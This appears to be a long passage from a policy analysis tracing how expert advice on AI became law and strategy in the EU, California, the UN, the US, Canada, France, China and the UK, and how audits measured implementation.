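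Expert advice had a much more direct route into law in the European Union, because the European Commission, the Union's executive, appointed the experts and later wrote the bill. In June 2018 it named 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. In April 2019 the group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements for any AI system, all of them voluntary. The AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, made some of them compulsory, mostly for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, credit or policing.

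| Requirement in 2019 | What the AI Act did with it |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Duty for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duty for high-risk systems, with risk management |
| Privacy and data governance | Duty on the quality of data; privacy stays mainly with existing law |
| Transparency | Duty for high-risk systems, and for chatbots and deepfakes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Duty to check data for bias |
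| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Duties to keep records and documentation |

Some of the wording survived the change. In its checklist, the group asked developers whether they had provided a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Article 14 of the Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Act's preamble also names the group and lists its seven principles, but describes them as non-binding. The European Parliament tried in 2023 to put general principles for all AI systems into the operative text, but the negotiators left them in the preamble, so nobody can be fined for breaking them.

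The Act's legal structure, however, came from European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer assesses a product, documents it and puts a CE mark on it before sale. This explains much of the difference between the two lists, because the drafters kept the requirements they could turn into documentation and dropped or softened the others. A regulator can inspect a log or a test result, but it has no obvious way to inspect societal well-being.

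Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, thought the guidelines had been softened. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained in 2019 that the final text listed only "critical concerns". He called the result ethics washing. Those concerns included social scoring, and the Act later banned some kinds of it along with several other practices, though by then civil society groups and the Parliament had been pressing for bans for years.

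Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office as president of the European Commission, and she would hardly have needed the guidelines to keep that promise. The group's contribution was probably the vocabulary. The duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

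### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. Newsom said he would ask experts for a better approach, which led to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, one of the two Stanford professors behind the 2020 proposal for a research cloud; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court.

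The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders be able to test models, the law protect whistleblowers, and developers report serious incidents to the state, but it did not support any particular bill. In July Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, and announced that he had based it on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

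SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The legislature credits the working group by name in the law's opening findings. At least in its text, the law is one of the closest matches to an advisory body's recommendations in AI policy, and it followed the advice by about three months.

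The evidence that SB 53 would have been different without the working group is much weaker. The vetoed bill of 2024 already had whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and Wiener had put whistleblower protection into SB 53 before the group published its draft. The definition of a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. The working group had warned against relying on computing power alone, and the legislature partly followed that advice by adding a revenue test of $500 million for the heaviest duties. An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to the group's views on outside scrutiny because it required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

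The working group's main contribution may have been political. Newsom had rejected one bill and needed a reason to sign another, and a panel he had chosen gave him one. Wiener got a list of measures that the governor could not easily disown. Comparing only the report and the law would not show this. Researchers would also have to check the bill Wiener had failed to enact a year earlier, which already contained most of the important wording.

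### The United Nations panel

The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024. The first two were to create an international scientific panel and to hold a regular policy dialogue between governments. The others included setting up a global fund, an exchange for technical standards and an AI office in the UN's secretariat.

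Three days after the report came out, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised both the panel and the dialogue. The report came too late to change a text that diplomats had been negotiating since the spring, so any influence must have come through conversations and the interim report that the advisory body had published the previous December. Canada and France had already proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, modeled on the UN's climate panel.

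In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution that created the two bodies but none of the others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they are to summarize the evidence in a report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

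The governments implemented the report's advice by appointing more advisers, so any effect on an AI system or a national law would require at least one more report. The American vote also matters more than its weight in the tally, because American companies build most of the leading models.

### A commissioned report that nobody carried

The US State Department paid Gladstone AI, a very small company, about $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people in government, industry and research, and published *Defense in Depth* in March 2024 with a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views. The report recommended that Congress make it illegal to train AI models above a certain level of computing power without permission, and that a new federal agency set the level. It also recommended that the government consider banning the publication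 of powerful models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work.

The report got wide press attention, mainly for its warning of an "extinction-level" threat. Congress enacted none of these measures. When the report appeared, Greg Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Time magazine that he thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computing power.

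The measures were far more drastic than anything the National Security Commission had asked for, which is probably the main reason they failed. Legislators who had reduced a five-year pilot to a feasibility study were not going to require licenses for AI training on a contractor's advice. Gladstone also lacked the commission's support in Congress. Members of Congress had appointed most of the commissioners, and the chairman of the relevant subcommittee was waiting for their draft. Gladstone's contract was with the department's bureau for arms control and nonproliferation, which had no authority to regulate American AI companies.

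## Audits: whether national AI strategies were carried out

After a government turns advice into a strategy, law or presidential order, officials still have to carry it out, and auditors check whether they did. Since 2017 many governments have published national AI strategies, with plans for research, training and the use of AI by business and the state. Auditors or evaluators have examined the American, Canadian and French efforts in some detail. China set more precise targets than any of these countries, but there seems to be no comparable public audit of its plan.

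An auditor first divides the document into separate duties, often by looking for the word "shall", and decides what will count as proof that each was done, such as a published report or a statement by the responsible agency. The auditor then searches for that proof and classifies each duty as done, not done or unknown.

Deciding what counts as a requirement, and whether it was met, takes judgement. Anyone can check whether a ministry published a plan within 90 days, but an official who must "consider" AI when drafting a budget may do so without leaving a record. Auditors can also treat a long sentence as one duty or as three. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported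 "over 100" in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). Completion percentages from different audits are therefore hard to compare, even for the same order.

### What survived from the 2016 White House report

In October 2016, a month before the presidential election, the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Officials on the council's new subcommittee on machine learning and AI wrote the report after five public workshops and 161 written responses, and made 23 recommendations to their own government.

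Few of the 23 recommendations would be easy to audit. Four call for action by groups outside the federal government, such as universities and industry. Only one of the 23 has a deadline. Recommendation 15 asked the president's staff to publish a second report, on automation and jobs, by the end of the year, and the White House released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on 20 December. That counts as implementation by any standard, but the recommendation probably changed nothing, because the letter introducing the October report had already promised the second one. Recommendation 23 asked the government to complete a single policy on autonomous weapons but set no deadline, so an auditor could never mark it as late.

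Some of the work continued after the change of president. In August 2018 the Trump administration told its Select Committee on AI, a group of senior officials, to revise the research plan that had accompanied the 2016 report. The committee kept all seven of the plan's strategies and added one, on partnerships with business. The Biden administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* added a ninth, on international collaboration. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists the first strategy in its *2016–2019 Progress Report* as "Make long-term investments in AI research", which is close to what recommendation 13 asked for. The subcommittee still appeared in the GAO's list of federal AI bodies in September 2025, nine years after its creation, which shows that it has a charter but not how active it is.

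The research plan probably survived because it largely described work that agencies already wanted to do, both parties favoured the research, and the plan closed no programmes and regulated no companies. For the same reasons, its survival is weak evidence that the 2016 report changed what agencies did.

### Forty-five legal duties

Later audits concerned legally binding duties. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether federal agencies had carried out one act of Congress and two executive orders, which are binding presidential instructions to agencies. President Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership told agencies to promote AI research, share data and plan how they would regulate AI. His 2020 order on trustworthy AI set nine principles for the government's own use of AI and told agencies to publish lists of their uses. The AI in Government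 Act of 2020 called for guidance on buying and using AI and for a new civil service job category for AI specialists.

Between late October and mid-November 2022, the researchers searched public records for evidence on every line that required an action. Some duties had deadlines, some had none, and some, such as giving AI priority in annual budgets, were ongoing. Where the evidence was ambiguous, the researchers gave agencies the benefit of the doubt. They released their first results that December.

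The paper reported that fewer than 40 per cent of the 45 duties could be verified as implemented, which is generous, because its detailed results give 27 per cent. The counts below are calculated from the percentages for each law.

| Law | Duties | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order, 2019 | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI order, 2020 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
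| AI in Government Act, 2020 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The published paper contains two errors. The text gives the number of implemented duties as 11, but 11, 26 and 7 add up to 44, not 45, and 27 per cent of 45 is 12. The summary table also seems to have its "implemented" and "not implemented" headings swapped. As printed, it shows the act as the best implemented of the three laws, although according to the text agencies had met none of the act's four deadlines.

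Several of the 12 completed items were late. Officials finished the 2019 order's required report on using cloud computing for research about 16 months after the deadline. The White House budget office was also about 16 months late with its guidance on regulating AI. The missing items included the job category for AI specialists, an estimate of how many the government needed, and guidance on buying and using AI.

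Lawrence and colleagues looked more closely at two duties that applied to many agencies at once. The first was to publish a plan for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to do so, five had. These five included the Department of Energy, which wrote "None" in every section of the official form, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, ten regulatory barriers to the use of AI and four actions it planned to take.

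The second duty was to publish an inventory of AI uses. Of 220 agencies that might have had to comply, 168 (76 per cent) had published nothing. Many small agencies might have had no AI to list, so the researchers also examined 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI. Of these, 23 had no inventory. Some published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it used on travellers, although it had built a public website about it.

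Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. Nobody had published a list of the agencies that had to write regulatory plans, and a member of the Select Committee on AI did not answer when the researchers asked about it. They acknowledged that agencies may also ignore an order if they expect the next president to drop it. Trump signed the trustworthy AI order in December 2020, after losing the election, and agencies had verifiably carried out only 2 of its 16 duties. But agencies did no better with the act, which a new president could not simply cancel because Congress had passed it. The shortage of expertise and leadership therefore looks like the better general explanation, though expectations about the next president may have made the order's results worse.

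### Why "not verified" differs from "not done"

The largest group in the Stanford results is the 26 items whose status is unknown. The implementation rate was between 27 per cent, if agencies had done none of these, and 84 per cent, if they had done all of them. The study could not determine the actual rate within that range, so the finding that fewer than 40 per cent were verified does not show that more than 60 per cent were ignored.

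How much a failed search proves depends on what the law requires. If an agency must publish something on its website and nobody can find it there, the agency has failed, or has at least defeated the purpose of the requirement. But finding no public record that an agency took part in required meetings proves very little. The researchers argued that the difficulty of finding out whether agencies had complied was itself a bad result, which is fair for laws meant to build public trust.

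The public record can mislead about whether an agency has carried out a duty. For example, the 2020 order told the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to list programmes that move staff temporarily between agencies and could spread AI skills. In November 2022 the Stanford researchers could not establish whether it had done so. The office later told the GAO that it had created the list after requesting data in June 2023, so it had probably not done the work in 2022. It published the list only in February 2024, so for some months an outside searcher would not have found it, although by the office's account it existed.

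The GAO could question officials as well as search for documents. Its 2023 report, *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, examined 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI duties specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. This is a better result than Stanford's, but the GAO looked a year later, at bigger agencies and a different selection of duties. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned AI uses in their inventories, but only five had given complete information about each one.

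The GAO then made 35 recommendations of its own, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four. One concerned a public timetable for the budget office's AI guidance. In July 2024, the GAO marked it as implemented because Biden's 2023 order listed the office's tasks with deadlines. President Trump revoked the order six months later, but the GAO's 2025 total apparently still included the recommendation. The GAO also asked the White House science office to tell agencies which of them had to write regulatory plans, the question that the Stanford researchers could not get answered. The science office disagreed with the recommendation.

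### The 2023 order and its revocation

President Biden signed the order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023. It avoided several earlier faults by naming the official responsible for each task and usually giving a deadline. After 90 days the White House published a list of completed actions, which covered all 21 requirements then due.

The Stanford researchers counted a requirement as implemented only if they found public evidence of it apart from the White House's own list. They found that agencies had fully implemented 11 of the 21 requirements, or 52 per cent, and made progress on eight more, which raises the rate to 90 per cent if partial progress counts. They found nothing conclusive on the other two. The White House had listed all 21 as implemented.

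The researchers could easily verify the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing system that the National Security Commission had proposed, because it had a website and dozens of partners, but they could find no mention of a new Department of Transportation working group outside the White House list. They accepted that some secrecy was reasonable. For example, the Department of Homeland Security did not publish agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and even naming the agencies that had not finished might have revealed a weakness.

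Compliance appeared to have improved substantially a year later. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 per cent of agencies had published either a plan for complying with the budget office's 2024 rules on AI or a statement that they did not use AI. The comparable figure under the 2019 order was 12 per cent. The later group consisted of 35 large agencies, while the earlier one included small regulators, but that difference does not easily explain why all 24 of the largest agencies had complied within weeks of the deadline.

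Much of the new structure had little dedicated staff or funding. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, but 89 per cent of the officers whom the researchers could identify already had another job, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically requested AI funding from Congress in their 2025 budgets. The Stanford group suggested that its earlier audit and the congressional hearings that followed had contributed to the improvement. This is plausible, since eight agencies posted inventories or explanations soon after the first audit appeared, but the researchers were judging their own influence.

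The 2025 assessment came out on 17 January. Three days later Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Agencies had already done much of what the order required, but the revocation left a good part of that work without a legal basis. The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute it had set up under Biden.

Several duties survived in other forms. Congress had written the annual inventory into law in December 2022, so revoking an order could not end it. In April 2025 the budget office replaced Biden's rules with new ones that still required agencies to have chief AI officers and publish AI strategies. A 2025 GAO report listed 94 requirements that applied across the government as of July, some from Trump's own orders of 2019 and 2020, but did not check whether agencies were meeting them. The budget office and the White House science office declined to meet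 the GAO's auditors, although the science office commented in writing.

### Canada, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Canada became the first country to launch a national AI strategy. The government spent C$125 million over five years, mainly on researchers and three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. An official evaluation in 2022 found that the money had improved coordination and helped attract and keep AI researchers. A second phase, worth C$443.8 million from 2021 to 2031, added money to help companies develop and use AI.

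The responsible department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), evaluated this second phase itself. Its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) is much more favourable than the American audits, partly because it addressed a different question, whether the programme met a need and produced the expected results. The evaluators relied heavily on interviews and surveys. Of the professors whose research posts the strategy funded, 84 per cent considered it extremely important. Among companies with subsidised projects, 88 per cent said the programme had provided money they could not get elsewhere. This is evidence about what would have happened without the programme, but the companies have a reason to want the subsidy to continue.

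The evaluators had stronger evidence on training and equipment. The institutes trained between 37,000 and 47,000 people a year, and at each institute more than 80 per cent of participants gained skills or knowledge, against a target of 50 to 70 per cent. The managers of a $40 million project to give AI researchers more computing power chose the systems 21 months late, after procurement problems and disagreements over how to share the processors. By then large language models had greatly increased demand, and interviewees urged the government to learn from the delay before spending the $2 billion for computing that it had promised in 2024.

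Canadian businesses, however, were slow to use AI. The evaluators cited 4.7 per cent of firms using it in 2024, which put Canada 28th among OECD members, a group of mostly rich countries. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, made the same criticism in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, writing that leadership in research had not led to broad gains in productivity.

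The government largely agreed when it published ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) on 4 June, after consulting a 28-member task force and receiving more than 11,000 submissions. The strategy acknowledges "a major adoption gap", with only 12 per cent of businesses using AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. It praises Canadian research and the three institutes, but its chapter on the state of AI in Canada never names the 2017 strategy that funded them. The chapter reports strong research and slow adoption without mentioning that the government's first funding went almost entirely to research. The Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy* connects the two strategies, describing the new one as an attempt to fill gaps left by the old one.

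Firms did not adopt AI, but it would be unfair to call the 2017 strategy a failure for that reason, since adoption was hardly its aim. The criticism applies better to the second phase, which had $185 million for commercial work. It is also unclear how much credit the first phase deserves for Canada's scientific standing. The 2026 strategy attributes that reputation to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who were all famous in the field well before 2017. The first phase may have helped to keep such people and their students in Canada, and the 2022 evaluation credited it with doing so.

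### France's two reports and its audit court

The French national AI strategy began with an advisory report, delivered in March 2018 by a mission led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy the same month. It covered research and higher education, open data, support for the sectors most affected by AI, and ethics.

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, has since examined the strategy twice. Its first audit, in April 2023, covered research. The second, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), covered the whole strategy and sorted Villani's recommendations by whether the government had mostly carried them out by 2022, by 2025 or not yet. About a third were in the last group. The sorting criteria were fairly lenient, and the auditors relied partly on information from the strategy's own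 national coordinator, so an outsider might have found more unfinished work.

The auditors also compared what the state planned to spend in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, with what it committed.

| Area | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education other than doctorates | 128 | 0 |
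| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The French government committed 83 per cent of the money planned for the Villani strategy, but distributed it unevenly. Research received a third more than planned, the economy received less than a third of its planned share, and ordinary university courses received nothing. Ministers could tell the public that they had adopted the strategy, although they had carried out mainly its research section.

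Even these figures are approximate. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing consistent budget data for the auditors, because the money had come from many existing funds and the announced total had changed with political speeches. The Court could not establish a reliable figure for private spending. In 2023 it recommended a single budget document to track AI policy, and in 2025 it found that the government had only partly complied.

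The second phase of France's strategy was supposed to spread AI through the economy. The state planned to spend €1.1 billion on it from 2023 to 2025, a third less than first announced, and had spent only 35 per cent of that by the end of June 2025. In the government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the prime minister wrote that the second phase had made the spread of AI possible. Later that year the Court concluded that the expected acceleration had not happened.

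The Court was more positive about research and generative AI. France rose from 13th to fifth place between two successive editions of the Global AI Index, an international ranking. It had one company building generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten a short time later. The auditors gave the strategy some of the credit. But a sudden rise of eight places is an odd result for seven years of gradual investment, and the strategy's second phase had not anticipated generative AI. Officials moved money to it after ChatGPT appeared.

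In September 2023 the French government set up a second advisory body, a commission on AI chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot. In March 2024 the commission made 25 recommendations and asked for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years. The €1.1 billion planned for the whole second phase of the national AI strategy was less than a quarter of what the commission wanted for one year. The commission clearly had the government's attention, and Bouverot organised the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as Macron's envoy. At the summit Macron announced a third phase of the strategy and €109 billion of investment, mostly private. If officials track that money as poorly as they tracked private spending in the first phase, auditors will not be able to find out how much of it arrived.

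In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy asked the government to review the first two phases target by target, including its aim of winning 10 to 15 per cent of the world market for embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as cars and machines, by 2025. The Court had described the results in that field as mixed.

### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set numerical targets for the core AI industry and for the wider industries that depend on it.

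| Year | Core industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Position in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 150 billion | More than 1 trillion | Level with the most advanced countries |
| 2025 | More than 400 billion | More than 5 trillion | Leading in some areas |
| 2030 | More than 1 trillion | More than 10 trillion | The main centre of AI innovation |

By official Chinese estimates, the core AI industry was worth well over 500 billion yuan in 2023, so it passed the 2025 target early. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, though this looks like the clearest success of any national strategy. Statisticians have to decide which companies belong to the "core", and a wider definition raises the total without any company selling more. The planners may also have chosen a target they expected the industry to reach anyway.

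Foreign reactions are another kind of evidence about whether China met its target for its position in the world. The French prime minister opened the 2025 strategy document by citing the sudden appearance that January of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had surprised Western competitors, and called for Europe to wake up. Governments had been just as alarmed by Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1981, and had greatly overestimated it. DeepSeek is stronger evidence because it had released a working model, while Japan had only announced a plan. But DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. State spending on universities and computing may have helped it find engineers, but that is a much looser connection than the confident timetable in China's plan suggests.

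### Offices, money and results

Offices are the easiest thing for these governments to show. Canada has three AI institutes, France has a national coordinator, and American agencies have chief AI officers. An auditor can confirm from a website that an office exists, but finding out whether it accomplishes anything takes much more work. France could give its auditors only estimates of what it had spent on its strategy, though spending should be nearly as easy to prove as an office's existence.

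Results are harder still to judge, partly because they are not best in the countries with the earliest or most expensive strategies. Canada had a strategy first, but its 2026 strategy reports that about 8 per cent of its small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, compared with 18 per cent in France, 26 per cent in Germany and between 29 and 42 per cent in the leading Nordic countries. France's audit court is disappointed with the spread of AI there, although French firms use it at more than twice the Canadian rate. National surveys may define AI and small businesses differently, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between Canada and the Nordic leaders.

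Canada now aims to raise AI adoption among all businesses from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. Statistics Canada already surveys firms about their use of AI, so it will be possible to check whether the country meets that target. Measuring the strategy's own contribution will be harder. The government forecasts that AI would raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year without the strategy, an estimate few strategies attempt. But over five years the two ends of that range differ by about four percentage points, which is more than the 3 per cent the strategy promises to add to GDP.

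## Recommendation counts: British AI reviews from 2017 to 2026

Since 2017 British ministers and parliamentarians have commissioned a series of AI reviews. Most made numbered recommendations and received a written reply, so readers can compare what governments accepted with what they carried out. The comparison is less precise than it looks, because ministers or their officials produced nearly every count of what was carried out.

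### The Hall and Pesenti review

In January 2017, UK ministers named AI as a major opportunity for the economy. In March they announced an independent review of the AI industry (UK government, 2017). They chose Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, the chief executive of an AI company, to carry it out. *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (Hall and Pesenti, 2017) contains 18 recommendations for helping the industry expand, covering skills, data, research and the use of AI.

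Ministers responded with the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, an agreement with industry worth nearly £1 billion in public and private money, without accepting or rejecting each recommendation individually. The table traces seven of the 18 recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2017 | What followed |
|---|---|
| 200 more PhD places a year | 16 training centres for 1,000 students over five years, announced in 2019 |
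| A master's programme paid for by industry, starting with 300 students | Up to 200 places, announced in 2019 |
| The Alan Turing Institute to become the national institute for AI | The institute added AI to its remit in 2017 |
| Guidance on explaining decisions made with AI | The data protection regulator and the institute published it in 2020 |
| Data trusts, through which organisations share data on agreed terms | Three pilots in 2019, but no national scheme |
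| An AI Council | Began work in 2019; ministers closed it in 2023 |
| A default right to mine published research by computer | No change in the law |

The government did best on training. Its doctoral centres provided for 1,000 students over five years, exactly the 200 a year requested. But the research councils already funded such centres in other subjects and might have added AI without being asked.

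Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the review's 18 recommendations were carried out. Hall wrote in an article for the National Infrastructure Commission that she and Pesenti wanted the AI Council partly to make sure somebody took their other recommendations forward. Ministers have since closed the council, which was the body best placed to keep that count.

### The Lords committee and its follow-up

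The House of Lords had meanwhile appointed its own committee, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI (A&O Shearman, *UK House of Lords AI Report*). This was a much wider question than Hall and Pesenti's. In April 2018 the committee published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, with 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations and a proposed ethical code.

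The government replied that June and relied heavily on the Sector Deal, which it had published ten days after the peers reported. It can't have negotiated the deal in ten days, so where ministers agreed with the committee by citing the deal, they were describing something they had already decided to do.

A Lords committee of this type ceases to exist once it has reported, so its members could not follow up with the government themselves. The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, did so instead. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, the Senior Deputy Speaker wrote to the science minister on 27 February 2020 and got an answer on 16 September, nearly seven months later. The pandemic probably accounts for much of the delay.

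The Liaison Committee published its findings on 18 December 2020. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the peers wanted national and local government to coordinate their AI policies better, and ministers to stop defining AI ethics and start building them into real systems. The committee reviewed progress by theme and did not mark each of the 74 items as done or not done, so its review gives no implementation rate. It also made new recommendations, which Baker McKenzie's *House of Lords Committee publishes new report* groups under public understanding, data, ethics, regulation, jobs and the role of government.

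The UK government's *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021) appeared 66 days later, on 22 February. Two law firms told their clients nearly opposite things about it. *No room for complacency* (2021), on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, said the government had committed to deliver on the promise of AI. Slaughter and May stated its conclusion in the title of its piece, *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*. Both firms could be right, because a government can commit to AI in general without committing to much of what a committee has proposed.

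The peers' recommendations included a Cabinet committee whose first task would be a national strategy. Ministers published a National AI Strategy in September 2021, but the AI Council had also called for one that January, so the peers can claim only part of the credit. The peers debated their follow-up on 25 May 2022, more than four years after the original report (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

### Fifty recommendations, 38 of them "met"

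In July 2024, the month it was elected, Keir Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write an AI plan. In January 2025 it published his AI Opportunities Action Plan together with its reply to each of the 50 recommendations.

In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), 47 of the 50 replies (94 per cent) begin with "Agree", two begin with "Partially agree", and one gives no verdict. The promises behind "Agree" varied widely. In at least 13 of the 47, the government promised only to explore, consider or scope something, counting five recommendations about data that it answered with "See above". In others, it agreed to less than Clifford had asked for.

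| No. | What Clifford recommended | What the government agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Set up a headhunting team as good as those of leading AI companies | Consider how to achieve this |
| 28 | Require all regulators to report every year on how they have enabled AI innovation | Request reports from regulators with significant AI activities |
| 39 | Create a service to expand successful pilots, with central funding | Scope the development of such a service |
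| 42 | Make compatible systems, reusable code and open source mandatory | Commit to these "whenever appropriate" |
| 43 | "Procure smartly from the AI ecosystem" | "DSIT will procure smartly from the AI ecosystem" |

DSIT was the science department, and nobody could show that it had failed to keep the last of these promises.

A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions, or 76 per cent. The wording is accurate but easy to misread, because officials measured progress against what ministers had promised in their reply, which was often less than Clifford had recommended. A department that had agreed to explore an idea could meet its commitment by exploring it and deciding against it.

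The government also tracked its own progress on Clifford's plan, using a public dashboard that the data science team at Number 10 built, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. The trade association techUK welcomed the results in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), but that title and its description of the commitments as "marked as met" show that it had reservations.

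*AI report card update* (2026), by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, gave the government "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that it had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. If that means the eight in the government's chapter on regulation, safety and assurance, ministers had met 4 of those 8 and 34 of the other 42 (81 per cent). Ministers seem to have found it easier to spend money and set up teams than to change rules.

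Some of the results are solid. The government now has the headhunting team, although it had promised only to consider one, and it has launched a scholarship for hundreds of master's students at nine universities. It has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit to invest up to £500 million in British AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for this work in October, after a change of prime minister, which is good evidence that the government remained committed to the recommendation.

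Other items would probably have happened without Clifford's recommendations. Ministers say AI now assists with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans. The NHS paid for this through the AI Diagnostic Fund, which the previous government announced in 2023. The previous government also commissioned Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that ministers switched on in July 2025.

The best evidence that Clifford changed a decision also comes from computing. In August 2024 ministers shelved £1.3 billion of inherited computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In January 2025 they agreed with Clifford that public AI computing should grow twentyfold by 2030, and that summer they gave Edinburgh £750 million for a supercomputer. Most advisers don't achieve a public reversal within a year, though ministers may always have meant to return to the project after reviewing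 their budget.

The five AI Growth Zones are areas where data centres get easier planning approval and access to power. Ministers credit them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but say they still have to move the zones "from designation to delivery".

One of Clifford's recommendations led mainly to more advice. He proposed that leading figures in each industry act as AI champions and write plans for adopting AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) shows that six plans appeared in June 2026, each with recommendations for government, industry and workers. When officials updated the notice in November, it still listed a seventh plan, for financial services, as due "this summer".

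How fully ministers accepted a recommendation turned out to be a poor guide to what they would do. They only partially agreed to a licensed collection of British cultural material for training AI, but 12 institutions, including the National Archives, are now testing a marketplace for such material. They also only partially agreed to use the immigration system to attract AI graduates, but have since widened three visa routes. They fully agreed to support the AI Security Institute and added that they intended to make it a statutory body, but in September 2026 it still had no statutory power.

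### One recommendation from 2017 to 2026

In recommendation 24, the one without a verdict, Clifford called for Britain to reform its rules on text and data mining, which means copying large numbers of works so that a computer can look for patterns in them. Since 2014 British law had allowed such copying without the copyright owner's permission only for non-commercial research.

Hall and Pesenti had recommended in 2017 that anyone with the right to read published research should by default have the right to mine it, as long as the resulting products did not replace the original works. This would have helped, for example, a drug company that paid for medical journals and wanted software to search them for promising compounds.

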